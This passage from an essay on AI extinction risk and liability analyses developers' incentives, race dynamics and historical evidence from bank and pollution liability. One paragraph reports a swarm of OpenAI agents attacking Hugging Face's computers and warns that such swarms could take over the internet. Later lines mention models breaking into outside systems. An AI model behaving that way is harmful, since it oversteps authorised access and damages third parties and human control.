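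The economist Dean Baker doubts that they mean it. In *The Big Whine* (2026), he compares them to a fertiliser company that announces its product could kill millions and keeps shipping it by the truckload. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that some leaders accept the argument in the abstract without picturing their own friends and children dead. Coxon, however, insisted that the warnings were not a marketing stunt. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes him as saying that executives tone down their language for the press and express fear in private.

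Fear may still have had some effect. Days after Coxon resigned, Amodei (2026) called for a slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and gave two reasons. AI was advancing much faster because it was helping to build its own successors, and a swarm of OpenAI agents had attacked the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He warned that a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. He also committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. His own survival may have been among his motives, but so may conscience, politics or the coming share sale.

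In November, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, though he wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

### Equal losses, unequal gains

People who face the same death can still disagree about whether to risk it, because they expect different rewards. Let a person's life without advanced AI be worth 1 to them. If AI succeeds, their life is worth 1 + g, where g is the gain. If it fails, they die, which is worth 0. With a probability of failure p, building AI is worth (1 − p)(1 + g) on average, and this is better than not building when:

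**p < g/(1 + g)**

A developer who expects success to double the value of her life (g = 1) will accept any risk below 50 per cent. A bystander who expects success to add a tenth to the value of his (g = 0.1) will accept only risks below about 9 per cent. At a risk of 10 per cent, the gamble is worth 1.8 to the developer and 0.99 to the bystander, compared with 1 for not gambling, so she wants to go ahead and he doesn't, although failure would kill them both.

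Money alone probably doesn't give developers such a large g. Another $20 billion would hardly double the value of life for someone who already has $280 million, so the risk of death might strongly deter a founder who cared only about money. But founders may also expect fame, power or the satisfaction of having cured diseases. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and that he himself survived a cancer that nobody could have treated fifty years ago. A patient with an incurable illness might have a larger g than any founder and want AI companies to hurry.

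The formula assumes that nothing a person cares about survives the catastrophe, but a few people in AI disagree. Yudkowsky and Soares quote an account in which Google's co-founder Larry Page called Musk a "specieist" for favouring humans over digital life. They also quote Richard Sutton, a pioneer of training AI by reward, who asked whether it would be so bad if AI killed everyone and took humanity's place. In *Suicidal Compassion*, Hendrycks (2026) warns that utilitarians at AI companies, who want to maximise total well-being, might risk extinction for a cosmos full of blissful AIs. If a developer values a world of AI successors at f, the condition becomes p < g/(1 + g − f). With g = 1 and f = 0.5, the highest risk she accepts rises from 50 to 67 per cent. There is no good evidence of how many developers think this way.

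### The risks Jones and Bostrom would accept

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones asks how much extinction risk a whole society should accept in return for growth. In his simplest model, a planner decides how long to run an AI that raises everyone's consumption by 10 per cent a year but has a 1 per cent chance each year of killing everyone. At the start, a year of life is worth six times a year's consumption. Another year of AI raises the value of being alive by about 1.7 per cent (10/6), which is more than the 1 per cent it puts at risk. As people grow richer, they value survival more relative to further consumption, and the planner switches the AI off once a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption.

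The answer depends heavily on how much people value extra wealth once they are rich. If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being (logarithmic utility), the planner runs the AI for 40 years, which raises consumption about 55-fold and brings the total risk of extinction to 33 per cent. If well-being instead levels off towards a ceiling (risk aversion of 2), the planner stops after four and a half years, at a total risk of about 4 per cent. In this case even infinite wealth would make life only a sixth better, so g can't exceed 1/6 and nobody should accept a one-off risk of more than 1 in 7.

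In Jones's model, everyone's consumption grows at the same rate. Suppose instead, with logarithmic utility, that the AI raises a developer's consumption by 20 per cent a year and a bystander's by 5 per cent, and that each year of running it carries a 1 per cent risk of extinction. The developer would run it for 70 years and accept a 50 per cent chance of extinction over that time. The bystander would never switch it on, because the first year would add only 5/6 of a per cent to the value of his life, which is too little to justify a 1 per cent chance of losing it.

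Jones also finds that people should accept much more risk if AI lets them live longer, because they are then risking years of life to gain years of life. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, builds his case on this. He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, since ageing will kill everyone now alive. In his simplest model, people have 40 years left on average, and a successful superintelligence would let them live 1,400. That makes g equal to 34 and the highest acceptable risk 97 per cent.

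Bostrom doesn't recommend a 97 per cent gamble. His more detailed models allow for safety research, a preference for earlier years, and the possibility that the thousandth year of life is worth less than the fiftieth, but he still concludes that high probabilities of catastrophe are often worth accepting. He counts only people who exist now, and he warned when he posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* online that a complete judgement would have to include other considerations. Häggström replied that he finds the case for speeding up AI abhorrent in present circumstances.

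If Bostrom is right about the rewards, his argument is the best support for the shared-death objection. Developers and bystanders would both be risking their lives for nearly the same centuries of extra life, so they would accept similar risks. But this holds only if AI gives everyone those centuries. If success added only 20 years to each life, someone with 10 years left would accept a risk of up to 67 per cent, while someone with 60 years left would accept only up to 25 per cent.

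A high threshold also doesn't justify rushing. Suppose five more years of safety work would cut the risk from 20 to 10 per cent, and success still means 1,400 years of life. Launching now gives everyone 1,120 years on average. A person with a 95 per cent chance of living through the delay should wait, because waiting would give them about 1,200 years on average. A person with a one in three chance of living that long would expect only 420 years by waiting, and should want to launch at once. Both would die in the same catastrophe, but each has a selfish reason to impose their own timetable on the other.

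### One life among 8.2 billion

A developer who would die in a catastrophe has a reason to make it less likely, whether or not he decides to build. The example based on Shavell's model suggests how strong that reason is. In it, a company worth $1.75 trillion spent $5.6 billion on precautions against extinction, while the best amount for society was $113 billion. If the company also counts the lives of 5,300 employees at $10 million each, it stands to lose another $53 billion, and its spending rises to $5.9 billion. Rich people will pay more to stay alive, so $100 million each may be a better estimate, but even then the company spends only $8.2 billion.

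This kind of calculation works only for small risks. Hardly anyone would take a 50 per cent chance of death for half the price they put on their life, so fear for themselves could well stop selfish developers from taking a very large risk. It is less likely to stop them from taking a small one. Climbers on Everest accept a roughly 1 per cent chance of dying, and a founder might accept the same to win the race to superintelligence. A 1 per cent chance of human extinction amounts to 82 million expected deaths, of which the founder's own accounts for one hundredth of a death.

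The gap is wider if future generations count. Häggström cites an estimate by Bostrom that at least 10¹⁶ more people could live on Earth. On that estimate, a one-in-a-million chance of extinction means an expected loss of 10 billion lives. Philosophers dispute whether people who are never born lose anything. Häggström has some sympathy for the argument from future generations but now considers it unnecessary, because the people alive today are reason enough to be careful.

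Developers would also survive most disasters short of extinction. If a model helped someone release a virus that killed a million people at random, a founder would have about a 1 in 8,200 chance of being among them. The real chance would probably be lower, since the rich can isolate themselves and pay for good medical care. Baker argues that disasters that would destroy the company responsible, but not humanity, are more likely than extinction. The objection that developers would die with everyone else doesn't apply to those disasters, so a founder would mostly be risking his shares and his reputation.

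### When rivals would build it anyway

Fear of death deters people from building AI only if they think that holding back would make them safer. Yudkowsky and Soares describe an OpenAI researcher who sees the danger but reasons that OpenAI will probably destroy the world even if she resigns, and that if OpenAI closes, Google will do it instead. By staying, she at least gets a large salary, and perhaps power and fame if everyone survives. This argument for staying can be strong, but Yudkowsky and Soares think it explains only part of what happens at AI companies.

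Suppose rivals will build superintelligence whatever the researcher does, and it has a 20 per cent chance of killing everyone. If it goes well, her life will be worth 1.10 if she stayed out and 1.15 if she joined. Her joining raises the risk by one percentage point.

- If nobody builds it, her life is worth 1.
- If rivals build it and she stays out, it is worth 0.80 × 1.10, or 0.88.
- If rivals build it and she joins, it is worth 0.79 × 1.15, or about 0.91.

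She would rather nobody built it, and she wouldn't start the project on her own. But most of the danger exists whether or not she joins, so she compares 0.91 with 0.88 and joins. If ten such people each add a percentage point, the risk rises from 20 to 30 per cent, and each of them feels responsible for a thirtieth of it. Unlike in Tan's model, the catastrophe still counts in each person's decision, but only as the small risk that person adds.

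The companies' history fits this pattern. Häggström recounts that DeepMind's founders wanted to build superintelligence for everyone's benefit, that OpenAI's founders distrusted DeepMind, and that distrust of OpenAI then led to the founding of both Anthropic and xAI. The founders of each new company may have sincerely hoped it would be safer than the last, but the number of companies racing grew from one to four. Musk, who had once called AI far more dangerous than nuclear weapons, said in 2025 that he had realised it was happening with or without him, and that "you can either be a spectator or a participant."

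Coxon drew the opposite conclusion from the same facts. In an interview on TPT, a public television station, the reporter Amrith Ramkumar said that Coxon had moved to Anthropic for its reputation for safety, but decided within months that competition and the race with China made it impossible for any private company to develop AI safely. Bessent, the Treasury Secretary, told CNBC that the companies "can slow down any time they want to". They can, but a company that slows down alone gives up the prize and may remove little of the danger. Amodei's call for coordination therefore makes sense, because an agreement that bound every company would let each one trade its lead for a real reduction in risk.

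An appeal to rivals is also a convenient excuse. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that AI researchers now say China would otherwise build the technology first, although nobody gave that reason when OpenAI began. Häggström adds that Chinese leaders are unlikely to want to destroy the world any more than American leaders do. Here the shared-death argument is a reason to expect a treaty to hold.

Amodei's better defence is that Anthropic's presence makes everyone safer. He writes that when recruits tell other companies they chose Anthropic for some responsible practice, those companies become much more interested in adopting it. If joining the race lowered the risk in the example from 20 to 18 per cent, bystanders would gain too, and the value of their lives would rise from 0.88 to 0.90. But Amodei concedes that a company at the front also speeds up the whole field. It is therefore uncertain whether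 a careful company adds to the danger or reduces it, and the company making that judgement has a stake in the answer.

### Who ends up building

People who expect AI to kill them can choose another career, so the threat of death partly determines who builds AI. Suppose the true risk is 20 per cent, and ten capable teams, all of whom want to live, will each build only if they estimate the risk at below 9 per cent. If each team independently has a one in ten chance of making an estimate that low by mistake, there is a 65 per cent chance that at least one goes ahead, and any team that does will have underestimated the danger. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called this the unilateralist's curse in a 2016 paper.

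Yudkowsky and Soares say they spoke to many founders of AI companies before they founded them, and that the people who truly understood the threat didn't start one. But the founders' stated odds of catastrophe don't look unusually low. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, cites a 2024 survey by Grace and colleagues of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences, most of them academics with no company ties. Over half thought there was at least a 10 per cent chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Alexander also notes that company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that only people who dismissed the danger started them.

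The founders may differ from other worried people mainly in how much they trust themselves. Häggström lists a macho "we can handle it" culture among his explanations for the race. Someone can put the overall risk of catastrophe at 20 per cent and still believe that his own company would get it right. Taleb and Sandis's overconfident chief executives make the same mistake. Resignations can strengthen the effect, because when someone like Coxon leaves out of fear, the colleagues who remain are, on average, a little less afraid.

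### Nobody left to learn

Max Valier, an Austrian who had built a rocket car and a rocket plane by 1929, died in 1930 when one of his experimental engines exploded. Yudkowsky and Soares tell his story as one of several about inventors harmed by their own inventions. Valier had as much skin in the game as anyone could, and it didn't save him. But that one death ended his experiments and taught his apprentice, who went on to develop better safety precautions. A superintelligence that killed everyone would kill the reckless developer along with the careful rivals and any apprentice who could have learned from the accident.

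Until a catastrophe happens, a developer who takes the risk and survives looks the same as one who was never in danger. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed calling the highest extinction risk a person would accept from AI their Faust parameter. He gave his own as 2 per cent, arguing that AI might save humanity from other threats. Häggström warns against applying such a number separately to each new model. If every release carried a 2 per cent risk, humanity would have less than an even chance of surviving 35 of them. If it survived the first 34, the developers could still say that no release had caused a catastrophe.

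Smaller disasters could filter out careless companies instead, if they ruined those companies while everyone else survived to learn from them. The careless company would have to fail because of its carelessness, and its rivals would have to treat the failure as a warning rather than an opportunity. Amodei urged every frontier developer to act as if the Hugging Face incident had happened to it, which is roughly what Valier's apprentice did. OpenAI, the company responsible, stayed in business and released new flagship models in November.

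### Sharing a risk and asking permission

Häggström opens his paper with a taxi driver who finds a drawbridge rising in front of him. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone in the car, including the passenger's family. The passenger refuses, and it makes no difference that the driver would die too. If the driver had jumped without asking, sharing the risk would have shown that he was sincere, or in a hurry, but wouldn't have given him the right to decide for the others.

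Häggström notes that this driver at least asks, while Altman has asked almost none of the eight billion people whose lives a dangerous model would put at risk. But getting consent from each of them is impossible. If everyone had a veto, nobody could build anything that affected many people, and if projects could go ahead over some people's objections, that would no longer be informed consent as doctors understand it. Häggström proposes collective consent instead, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters know enough to judge it. Amodei partly agrees, writing that "society must have a say in how this technology is used".

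A ban also imposes a delay on people who never agreed to it. If AI would have cured a disease, some patients would die while voters deliberate, and Bostrom's comparison with surgery is persuasive because of them. But a surgeon who believes in an operation still needs the patient's consent, even if the surgeon has the same illness and plans to have the operation next. Children and future generations can't consent, so someone has to decide for them as a trustee. We usually want trustees to give up any private gain from the decision, which AI developers have not done.

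### If the danger is negligible

Many people think AI has almost no chance of killing everyone. Yann LeCun is the best known of them among AI researchers. Baker thinks a nuclear war started by an angry president is a far greater threat. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, worries instead about people using AI to oppress, hurt and kill others. The science writer Philip Ball (2026), in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, regards extinction by AI as a story the industry has imposed. The survey of mostly academic researchers counts against Ball's explanation but doesn't show that the fears are correct, since those researchers could all be wrong.

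If the sceptics are right, the shared-death objection fails for a different reason, which is that a death that isn't going to happen gives developers no reason to be careful. Someone defending the companies can't argue both that their staff would die in a catastrophe and that no such catastrophe is possible. The remaining harms would be those Franzen describes, along with accidents and cyberattacks. Developers would survive nearly all of these, so they would risk only their money, jobs and reputations.

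The sceptics' view also weakens part of the case against the companies. If extinction is ruled out, more of the possible harm is small enough for a company worth over $1 trillion to pay for, so limited liability matters less. Ordinary lawsuits could then make companies pay for much of the harm, provided that victims could prove what happened and courts could agree on who was responsible.

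## Whether personal exposure makes decision-makers more careful

Lawsuits prevent harm only if people take more care when they have more to lose. Two of the four premises in the argument about frontier developers depend on this: that the cap on their losses makes them take more risk, and that exposing them to more of the harm would make them take less. A good test needs something outside people's control, usually a law, to change what some of them could lose but not what others could. Otherwise, exposed people may be more careful only because cautious people chose to bear their own risks. Several such tests have come from American banks and factories.

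### New England bankers and their wives' property

Under traditional US marriage law, much of a wife's property passed to her husband, so his creditors could take it. During the 19th century, states passed laws that protected it. The New England laws limited the liability of bankers who married after the laws took effect, so two men running similar banks could have very different amounts at stake depending on when they married.

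In *For Richer, for Poorer*, Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran (2021) studied New England banks between 1867 and 1880. Some bank managers had less personal liability because they had married after a change in the law. Their banks borrowed more relative to their capital, made more risky and fraudulent loans, and were slower to admit losses. They also lost more capital and deposits in the depression of 1873 to 1878. The differences were greatest where the banker's liability had fallen most.

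Of the studies discussed here, this one comes closest to Taleb and Sandis's principle, because the bankers' own households would pay for the banks' losses. Its main weakness is that men who married after a law passed were probably younger on average than men who married before it, and young bankers may lend more recklessly regardless of the law. But age wouldn't easily explain why the effect grew with the amount of protection, unless younger bankers also had richer wives.

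### Shareholders who owed more than they had invested

Until 1933 most American bank shareholders had double liability. If the bank failed, they lost their shares and could also owe up to the shares' par value, the amount originally paid in for them. Paid-in capital was only about half of the average bank's equity, so double liability increased what shareholders could lose by only about 50 per cent. A few states instead gave shareholders of state-regulated banks ordinary limited liability.

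Aldunate, Jenter and colleagues (2021), in *Shareholder Liability and Bank Failure*, compared about 4,200 state-regulated banks with limited or double liability during the Great Depression. They matched six limited-liability states, including Alabama and Connecticut, to neighbours with double liability. They compared banks of similar size in the same Federal Reserve district, and chose areas where nationally regulated banks, which had double liability everywhere, had failed at similar rates. Between 1929 and February 1933, about 37 per cent of the limited-liability banks got into trouble, compared with 29 per cent of the double-liability banks. The table gives approximate rates calculated from their estimates.

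| What happened to the bank | Double liability | Limited liability |
|---|---|---|
| Closed permanently | 15.5% | 18.6% |
| Taken over by another bank | 8.6% | 14.5% |
| Closed for a time, then reopened | 3.3% | 2.4% |
| Raised new capital to replace losses | 2.1% | 2.8% |

Most of the gap comes from takeovers, which were usually a sign of failure in the Depression, though they aren't always. In 84 per cent of the takeovers with usable records, the banks involved wrote down their paid-in capital.

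Nobody could have identified the riskier banks from their published accounts, because in 1928 the two groups had similar amounts of debt and cash. The extra closures came mainly from loan defaults and much less from bank runs. Aldunate and colleagues infer that the limited-liability banks had either made worse loans before the crash or gambled more after their first losses.

Double liability also separates the effect of personal exposure on behavior from the effect of extra capital, which are hard to tell apart in modern banking. A bank with more capital can survive larger losses even if its managers behave no differently. But under double liability, the extra money arrived only after the bank had failed, so it couldn't have kept the bank open. The difference in failures must therefore have come from how people behaved beforehand.

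The study's weakness is that the law varied by state rather than by bank. Its thousands of banks came from only 12 states, and the two groups of states may have differed in other ways. When Aldunate and colleagues account for differences in banking regulation, the gap shrinks from 8.4 percentage points to 6.3. When they use national banks to adjust for local conditions, the gap grows to 10 points but becomes less certain, because chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in ten.

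Other studies disagree with one another. Benjamin Esty (1998) examined 84 publicly traded state banks in California, Illinois and Missouri in the early 20th century. According to Aldunate and colleagues' summary, he found that the value of banks with limited liability fluctuated more, though fluctuation is an indirect measure of risk. Charles Calomiris and Berry Wilson (2004) found the opposite in about 40 New York City banks between 1929 and 1933, and Kris Mitchener (2005) found no clear relationship between liability and bank closures across American counties.

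Richard Grossman's 2001 result is the hardest to reconcile with Taleb and Sandis's argument. Using state-level figures from 1892 to 1930, he found that limited liability was associated with more bank failures in normal times but fewer in crises. If that were right, double liability would have failed to protect banks in crises, when protection matters most. Aldunate and colleagues have better evidence because they compare similar banks in neighbouring places through the worst crisis, whereas state averages mix large city banks with tiny rural ones. But theirs is a single study of 12 states, so some doubt remains.

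The history also bears on the objection that unlimited shareholder liability would leave shares in dangerous companies with people who can't pay. Martin Van Buren, then governor of New York, worried that double liability would attract shareholders of "low character", but Aldunate and colleagues report that later research doesn't support this concern. Courts enforced the rule strictly, and in some states a seller stayed liable for up to a year if the buyer couldn't pay. The rule ended for political reasons. Many of the shareholders billed during the Depression had no part in running the banks, and the bills came when they could least afford to pay.

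### Factories after the Bestfoods ruling

Unlike depositors, who choose their bank, people who live near a toxic waste dump usually have no contract with the company that filled it. Superfund, an American law passed in 1980, lets the government make the owners and operators of a contaminated site pay to clean it up, often long after it has closed. If the operator was a subsidiary that has gone bankrupt, the question is whether its parent company has to pay.

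Before 1998, federal appeals courts disagreed about when a parent company was liable for its subsidiary's pollution. Some held the parent liable if it controlled the subsidiary, or merely could have controlled it. Others did so only if the parent had abused the corporate form, such as by committing fraud. The Supreme Court rejected the broader tests in *United States v. Bestfoods*. The ruling gave new protection to parent companies with factories in about half of the country, since those elsewhere already had it.

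Akey and Appel (2021), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, compared the two groups of factories from 1994 to 2003, using official records of toxic emissions for the plants of 6,953 parent companies. By their calculation, emissions into the ground rose by 5 to 9 per cent at the newly protected plants, relative to the others, in the five years after the ruling. Output and employment didn't change, but the plants became 15 to 17 per cent less likely to improve their production processes to reduce pollution, such as by installing better equipment.

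Several details suggest that the ruling was the cause. Factories with no parent company, which had nothing to gain from it, didn't pollute more. Emissions into air and water didn't rise detectably either, which fits because Superfund mainly covers pollution of the ground. As the judgment-proof model predicts, the increase was concentrated in subsidiaries that were slow to pay their suppliers, which were the most likely to go bankrupt and leave others to cover the cleanup costs.

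The size of the effect is much less certain. Nearly 85 per cent of the records in Akey and Appel's data show no ground emissions, and because zero has no logarithm, they added one to every figure before taking logarithms. On that scale, an increase from nothing to one pound of waste counts as much as an increase from 1,000 pounds to 2,001. Cohn, Liu and Wardlaw (2022), in *Count (and Count-Like) Data in Finance*, show that results obtained this way have no natural meaning as percentages and can have the wrong sign. They re-estimated one result from each of six papers on patents or toxic emissions using Poisson regression, and three of the six changed sign. Capponi and Qu (2025), in *Handling Sparse Non-negative Data in Finance*, list Akey and Appel among the users of the criticised method, but warn that Poisson regression can be far from the best alternative.

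Akey and Appel partly anticipated the problem. Their result barely changed when they added 1,000 instead of one before taking logarithms, and it held among plants that had already been polluting the ground before the ruling. The fall in pollution-reducing improvements doesn't depend on logarithms, because it measures only whether a plant made such a change. It is reasonable to believe that the protected factories took less care, but 5 to 9 per cent isn't a reliable measure of the extra waste.

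Exposing lenders to losses can also make a company more careful, provided the lenders can put pressure on it. The 2008 *Apex Oil* court ruling made it harder for companies to escape certain clean-up duties through bankruptcy, which left less money for their lenders. *Environmental Liabilities, Creditors, and Corporate Pollution* (2022) finds that lenders then charged the affected companies more, and that companies releasing the chemicals in question reduced their pollution if they were close to bankruptcy.

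### Bank chief executives in 2008

The best-known evidence against Taleb's principle comes from the financial crisis that made it popular. In *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis* (2011), Rüdiger Fahlenbrach and René Stulz studied nearly 100 American banks. They found no evidence that banks came through the crisis better if their chief executives had more at stake in the share price beforehand, and some evidence that those banks did worse. The executives had not sold their shares before the crash, and they lost about $30 million each on average.

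This comparison is weaker evidence than the studies of liability because no law determined how many shares each executive held. A board might give more shares to the head of a bank with a risky strategy, or a confident executive might ask for them. Fahlenbrach and Stulz also measured how well banks did for their shareholders, not how much damage they did to everyone else. Even so, anyone who thinks a large shareholding is enough to make a banker prudent has to explain why the effect did not appear in 2008.

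One explanation is that the executives had already taken out so much money that they weren't really exposed. Lucian Bebchuk, Alma Cohen and Holger Spamann made this case in *The Wages of Failure* (2010), a study of the top five executives at each of the investment banks Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers. Between 2000 and 2008 the Bear Stearns team received about $1.4 billion from cash bonuses and share sales, and the Lehman team about $1 billion, in each case more than their shares had been worth at the start of the period. They lost fortunes on paper when the banks collapsed, but they still came out well ahead over the whole period.

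The two studies are compatible, because executives can sell shares for years, keep a large holding out of confidence, and then lose it in a crash they didn't foresee. Bebchuk and his colleagues show that the executives' losses in 2008 are poor evidence that their pay had given them good incentives. They don't show that the money caused the risk-taking, and a study of two failed banks with no surviving bank for comparison couldn't show that.

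### Why more shares may not mean more care

Even an executive who never sold a share could have good reason to gamble, because a larger shareholding increases the gains from a risk as well as the losses. Suppose a bank's shares are worth 100 in total, and its managers can make risky loans that have an 85 per cent chance of adding 20 to the value of the shares and a 15 per cent chance of destroying the bank. The shareholders gain 2 on average (0.85 × 20 − 0.15 × 100). An executive with 1 per cent of the shares expects to gain 0.02, and one with 10 per cent expects to gain 0.2. Both will approve the loans, the larger shareholder more eagerly, although the depositors could lose far more than 100.

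With the kind of liability that American bank shareholders had before 1933, the shareholders would lose another 50 if the bank failed. The average result would then be 17 − 22.5, a loss of 5.5, so every shareholder would want to refuse, however many shares he owned. The extra liability changes the decision because it increases the loss without changing the gain.

Studies of liability and studies of shareholdings reach different results mainly because they examine different kinds of exposure. Fahlenbrach and Stulz compared executives with larger and smaller shareholdings, who could lose only what their shares were worth. The New England marriage laws, double liability and *Bestfoods* all changed how much people could lose beyond that. Aldunate and colleagues cite several studies in which tying bankers' interests to those of shareholders protected by limited liability led to excessive risk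 and hidden losses. They also cite Sjoerd van Bekkum (2016), who found that banks took less risk when their managers held more "inside debt", money such as a deferred pension that the bank owes its managers and may not pay if it fails. Like other lenders, these managers are owed nothing extra if a gamble succeeds.

Similarly, in Akey and Appel's data, the increase in pollution was concentrated in companies whose top executives' pay rose when the share price became more volatile, as the value of stock options does. How strongly their pay depended on the level of the share price made little difference. The factories in these subgroups also differed in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it is consistent with the arithmetic.

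Shares may still encourage some caution. In the example, executives care only about average outcomes, but someone with most of her wealth in one company has more reason to fear ruin than an investor who owns shares in many. That could make her more careful than her shareholders would like. The results from 2008 suggest that this fear was too weak to protect the banks, or that the executives didn't think ruin was likely.

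### Confident people with a lot to lose

In *Who Makes Acquisitions?* (2008), Ulrike Malmendier and Geoffrey Tate studied chief executives at several hundred large American companies between 1980 and 1994. When a company's share price has risen a long way, executives with options to buy its shares are usually wise to exercise them and invest the money elsewhere, because their jobs and reputations already depend on the company. Malmendier and Tate classed executives who instead held such options until they were about to expire as overconfident about their companies. These executives' odds of buying another company in a given year were 65 per cent higher than other executives'. When they announced a purchase, their company's share price fell by 0.9 per cent on average, compared with 0.12 per cent for the others, which suggests that investors thought the overconfident executives were overpaying.

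An executive might also hold options because he knows good news that the market doesn't, or because he enjoys risk. Malmendier and Tate considered both explanations and thought overconfidence fitted better. A bad purchase is very different from a disaster that harms strangers, but the executives who took the worst risks in this study had chosen to leave more of their own money at stake.

Taleb and Sandis cite this research in their footnote on overconfident chief executives, but they concede slightly more than they need to when they write that such executives take more risk "because they have skin in the game". Malmendier and Tate attribute both the large holdings and the bad purchases to overconfidence. On that account, the exposure didn't cause the recklessness, though it also didn't prevent it.

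The bank example shows how much exposure it takes to outweigh a mistake. Let q be the probability of failure that the executive believes in, whatever the true figure is. Counting only averages, she will refuse the loans if her side could lose more than:

**20 × (1 − q)/q**

If she correctly puts the chance of failure at 15 per cent, a possible loss of about 113 is enough to make her refuse, so the 150 at stake under double liability deters her. If she thinks the chance is 5 per cent, the possible loss must be 380, and if she thinks it is 1 per cent, it must be 1,980, almost 20 times the value of all the bank's shares. If she is certain that the loans are safe, no penalty will deter her. Exposure can therefore make up for moderate optimism, but the loss needed to deter her rises quickly as she becomes more optimistic, and exposure doesn't correct her estimate.

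Exposure might also correct people's mistaken beliefs by giving them a reason to investigate, but *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* (2014), by Ing-Haw Cheng, Sahil Raina and Wei Xiong, casts doubt on this. It examines the personal home purchases and sales of about 400 managers who worked with mortgage securities. If the managers had known that house prices were about to collapse, they would have sold or at least stopped buying. On average they did neither, and some groups bought more housing in the years before the crash. They had their own money at risk in the market they worked in and still misjudged it. Most were too junior to have set their banks' strategy, so the study doesn't show what the chief executives believed.

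Other companies have knowingly done harm. DuPont, the chemical company, caused environmental damage that eventually cost it around $1 billion. In *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?*, Shapira and Zingales used internal documents released in court to examine why, and concluded that neither ignorance nor bad luck explained it. They found that polluting was profitable for DuPont given the likely chance of getting caught, even if preventing the pollution would have cost less than the damage to people's health. This is a single, unusually well-documented case, but larger or more certain liability could change this kind of decision, whereas the managers who bought houses in 2006 needed better information.

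### What carries over to AI

Of all these cases, the polluting factories are most like AI developers. The people they harmed were strangers, the damage could take years to appear, and the company could reduce it by spending on precautions. The factories' owners responded to a change in the law by cutting precautions, even though most of the bills would have come much later, if at all. They did not make more goods as a result. If AI companies behave similarly, extra liability would increase their spending on safety without necessarily reducing their output, although output is more likely to fall where the main precaution is to delay a release.

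The evidence on shareholdings gives weaker support to the argument that AI founders will be careful because their fortunes are at stake. Anthropic's founders kept nearly all of their shares at the listing, which could mean they have tied their fate to the company's good conduct. Malmendier and Tate might have read it as a sign of overconfidence. It may mean neither, since the founders weren't free to sell many more. Each founder received roughly $280 million from the shares they did sell, about the average amount that each of the Bear Stearns executives took out before their bank collapsed.

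AI leaders who publicly warn of catastrophe aren't overlooking the danger, as the housing managers did, though they may still overrate their own company's ability to avoid it. More liability would help when a company understands a risk and finds it profitable to take, as DuPont did. It would do less to correct sincere misjudgement, which calls for outside testing or for giving someone with different beliefs a say in the decision.

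The example of the banks also suggests that published policies are a poor way to judge AI companies. Two banks with the same debts and cash in 1928 could hold very different loans. Similarly, two developers might publish similar safety commitments but differ in how many tests they skip when a rival is about to release a model.

#### The size of the loss and the prize

Extra liability would also have to be very large to match what is at stake in AI. Copying the old banking rule would add almost nothing, because it tied liability to par value, which for a modern American share is often a fraction of a cent. In the example based on Shavell's model, if shareholders of a company worth $1.5 trillion could owe another $1.5 trillion, the company's spending on precautions against a $10 trillion disaster would rise from $4.1 billion to $11 billion. That would halve the chance of disaster, but the spending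 would still be less than half of what society would want.

The decision to build would change less. For a project that would either double the company's value or destroy it, the highest risk worth taking for shareholders would fall from 50 to 33 per cent. For a bank whose gamble could add only a fifth to its value, liability of just half the value of its shares lowered the limit from 17 to 12 per cent. Both AI figures are far above the 0.09 per cent risk of extinction that society should accept, even with generous assumptions about the benefits.

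#### Losses that people survived

The banks and factories in these studies caused financial and environmental losses, but courts, creditors and government agencies still functioned and could make shareholders pay. The same is true of most harm AI might do, including harm costing many billions of dollars, so the studies are a fair guide to those cases. They provide no evidence about how people respond to a penalty that nobody would survive to enforce.

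Even where the courts survive, they have to identify who is responsible. When a bank failed, they could identify its shareholders from a list. Responsibility for pollution is harder to assign, since the average Superfund claim names nearly a dozen defendants, including former owners and the firms that transported the waste. Harm done with an AI model could involve the developer, a company that adapted the model, the customer who ran it and a criminal who misused it. Taleb and Sandis add that fear for their reputation does little to restrain people when they won't face the same situation again and nobody can trace the delayed harm to them.

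Banks also failed often enough for people to learn from the failures. By 1929 an American banker could remember the panic of 1907, and probably knew someone it had ruined. Nobody at a frontier developer has seen an AI catastrophe, so the threat of liability for one depends more on imagination than the threat of liability for a bank failure did.

Researchers also struggle to measure the effect of liability when failures are rare. About a third of the state banks in Aldunate and colleagues' sample got into trouble within four years, and detecting the effect still took thousands of banks. If only one bank in 1,000 had got into trouble, the sample would have included about four cases, too few to tell the two rules apart. There are only a handful of frontier developers, and a better estimate would not be worth a catastrophe at any of them. Any direct evidence on whether liability makes them careful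 will have to come from smaller incidents, such as data leaks and models that break into outside systems.

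## Strict liability and damages for near misses

How much an AI developer pays for a data leak or a break-in depends on what the victim has to prove in court. The usual rule for accidents in American law is negligence, which requires the victim to prove carelessness, while strict liability removes that requirement. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, gives the example of a tiger's owner, who in many places is liable for anyone the tiger hurts, whatever precautions the owner took.

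### How much of a risky activity to undertake

Both negligence and strict liability can make a developer careful. But in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980), Steven Shavell showed that only strict liability also makes the developer consider how much of the activity to undertake, because it must pay for harm that happens despite its care.

Suppose a developer can run up to five large tests of its AI agents in a year, worth $10 million, $8 million, $6 million, $4 million and $2 million to it. Each test does $10 million of expected harm to outsiders, or $4 million if the developer spends $1 million on monitoring. The developer buys the monitoring under both negligence and strict liability. Under negligence it owes nothing for the remaining harm, so each test costs it $1 million and it runs all five. Under strict liability it also pays for the $4 million of expected harm, so each test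 costs it $5 million and it runs only the three most valuable. The two it drops are worth $4 million and $2 million, less than the $5 million each would cost society.

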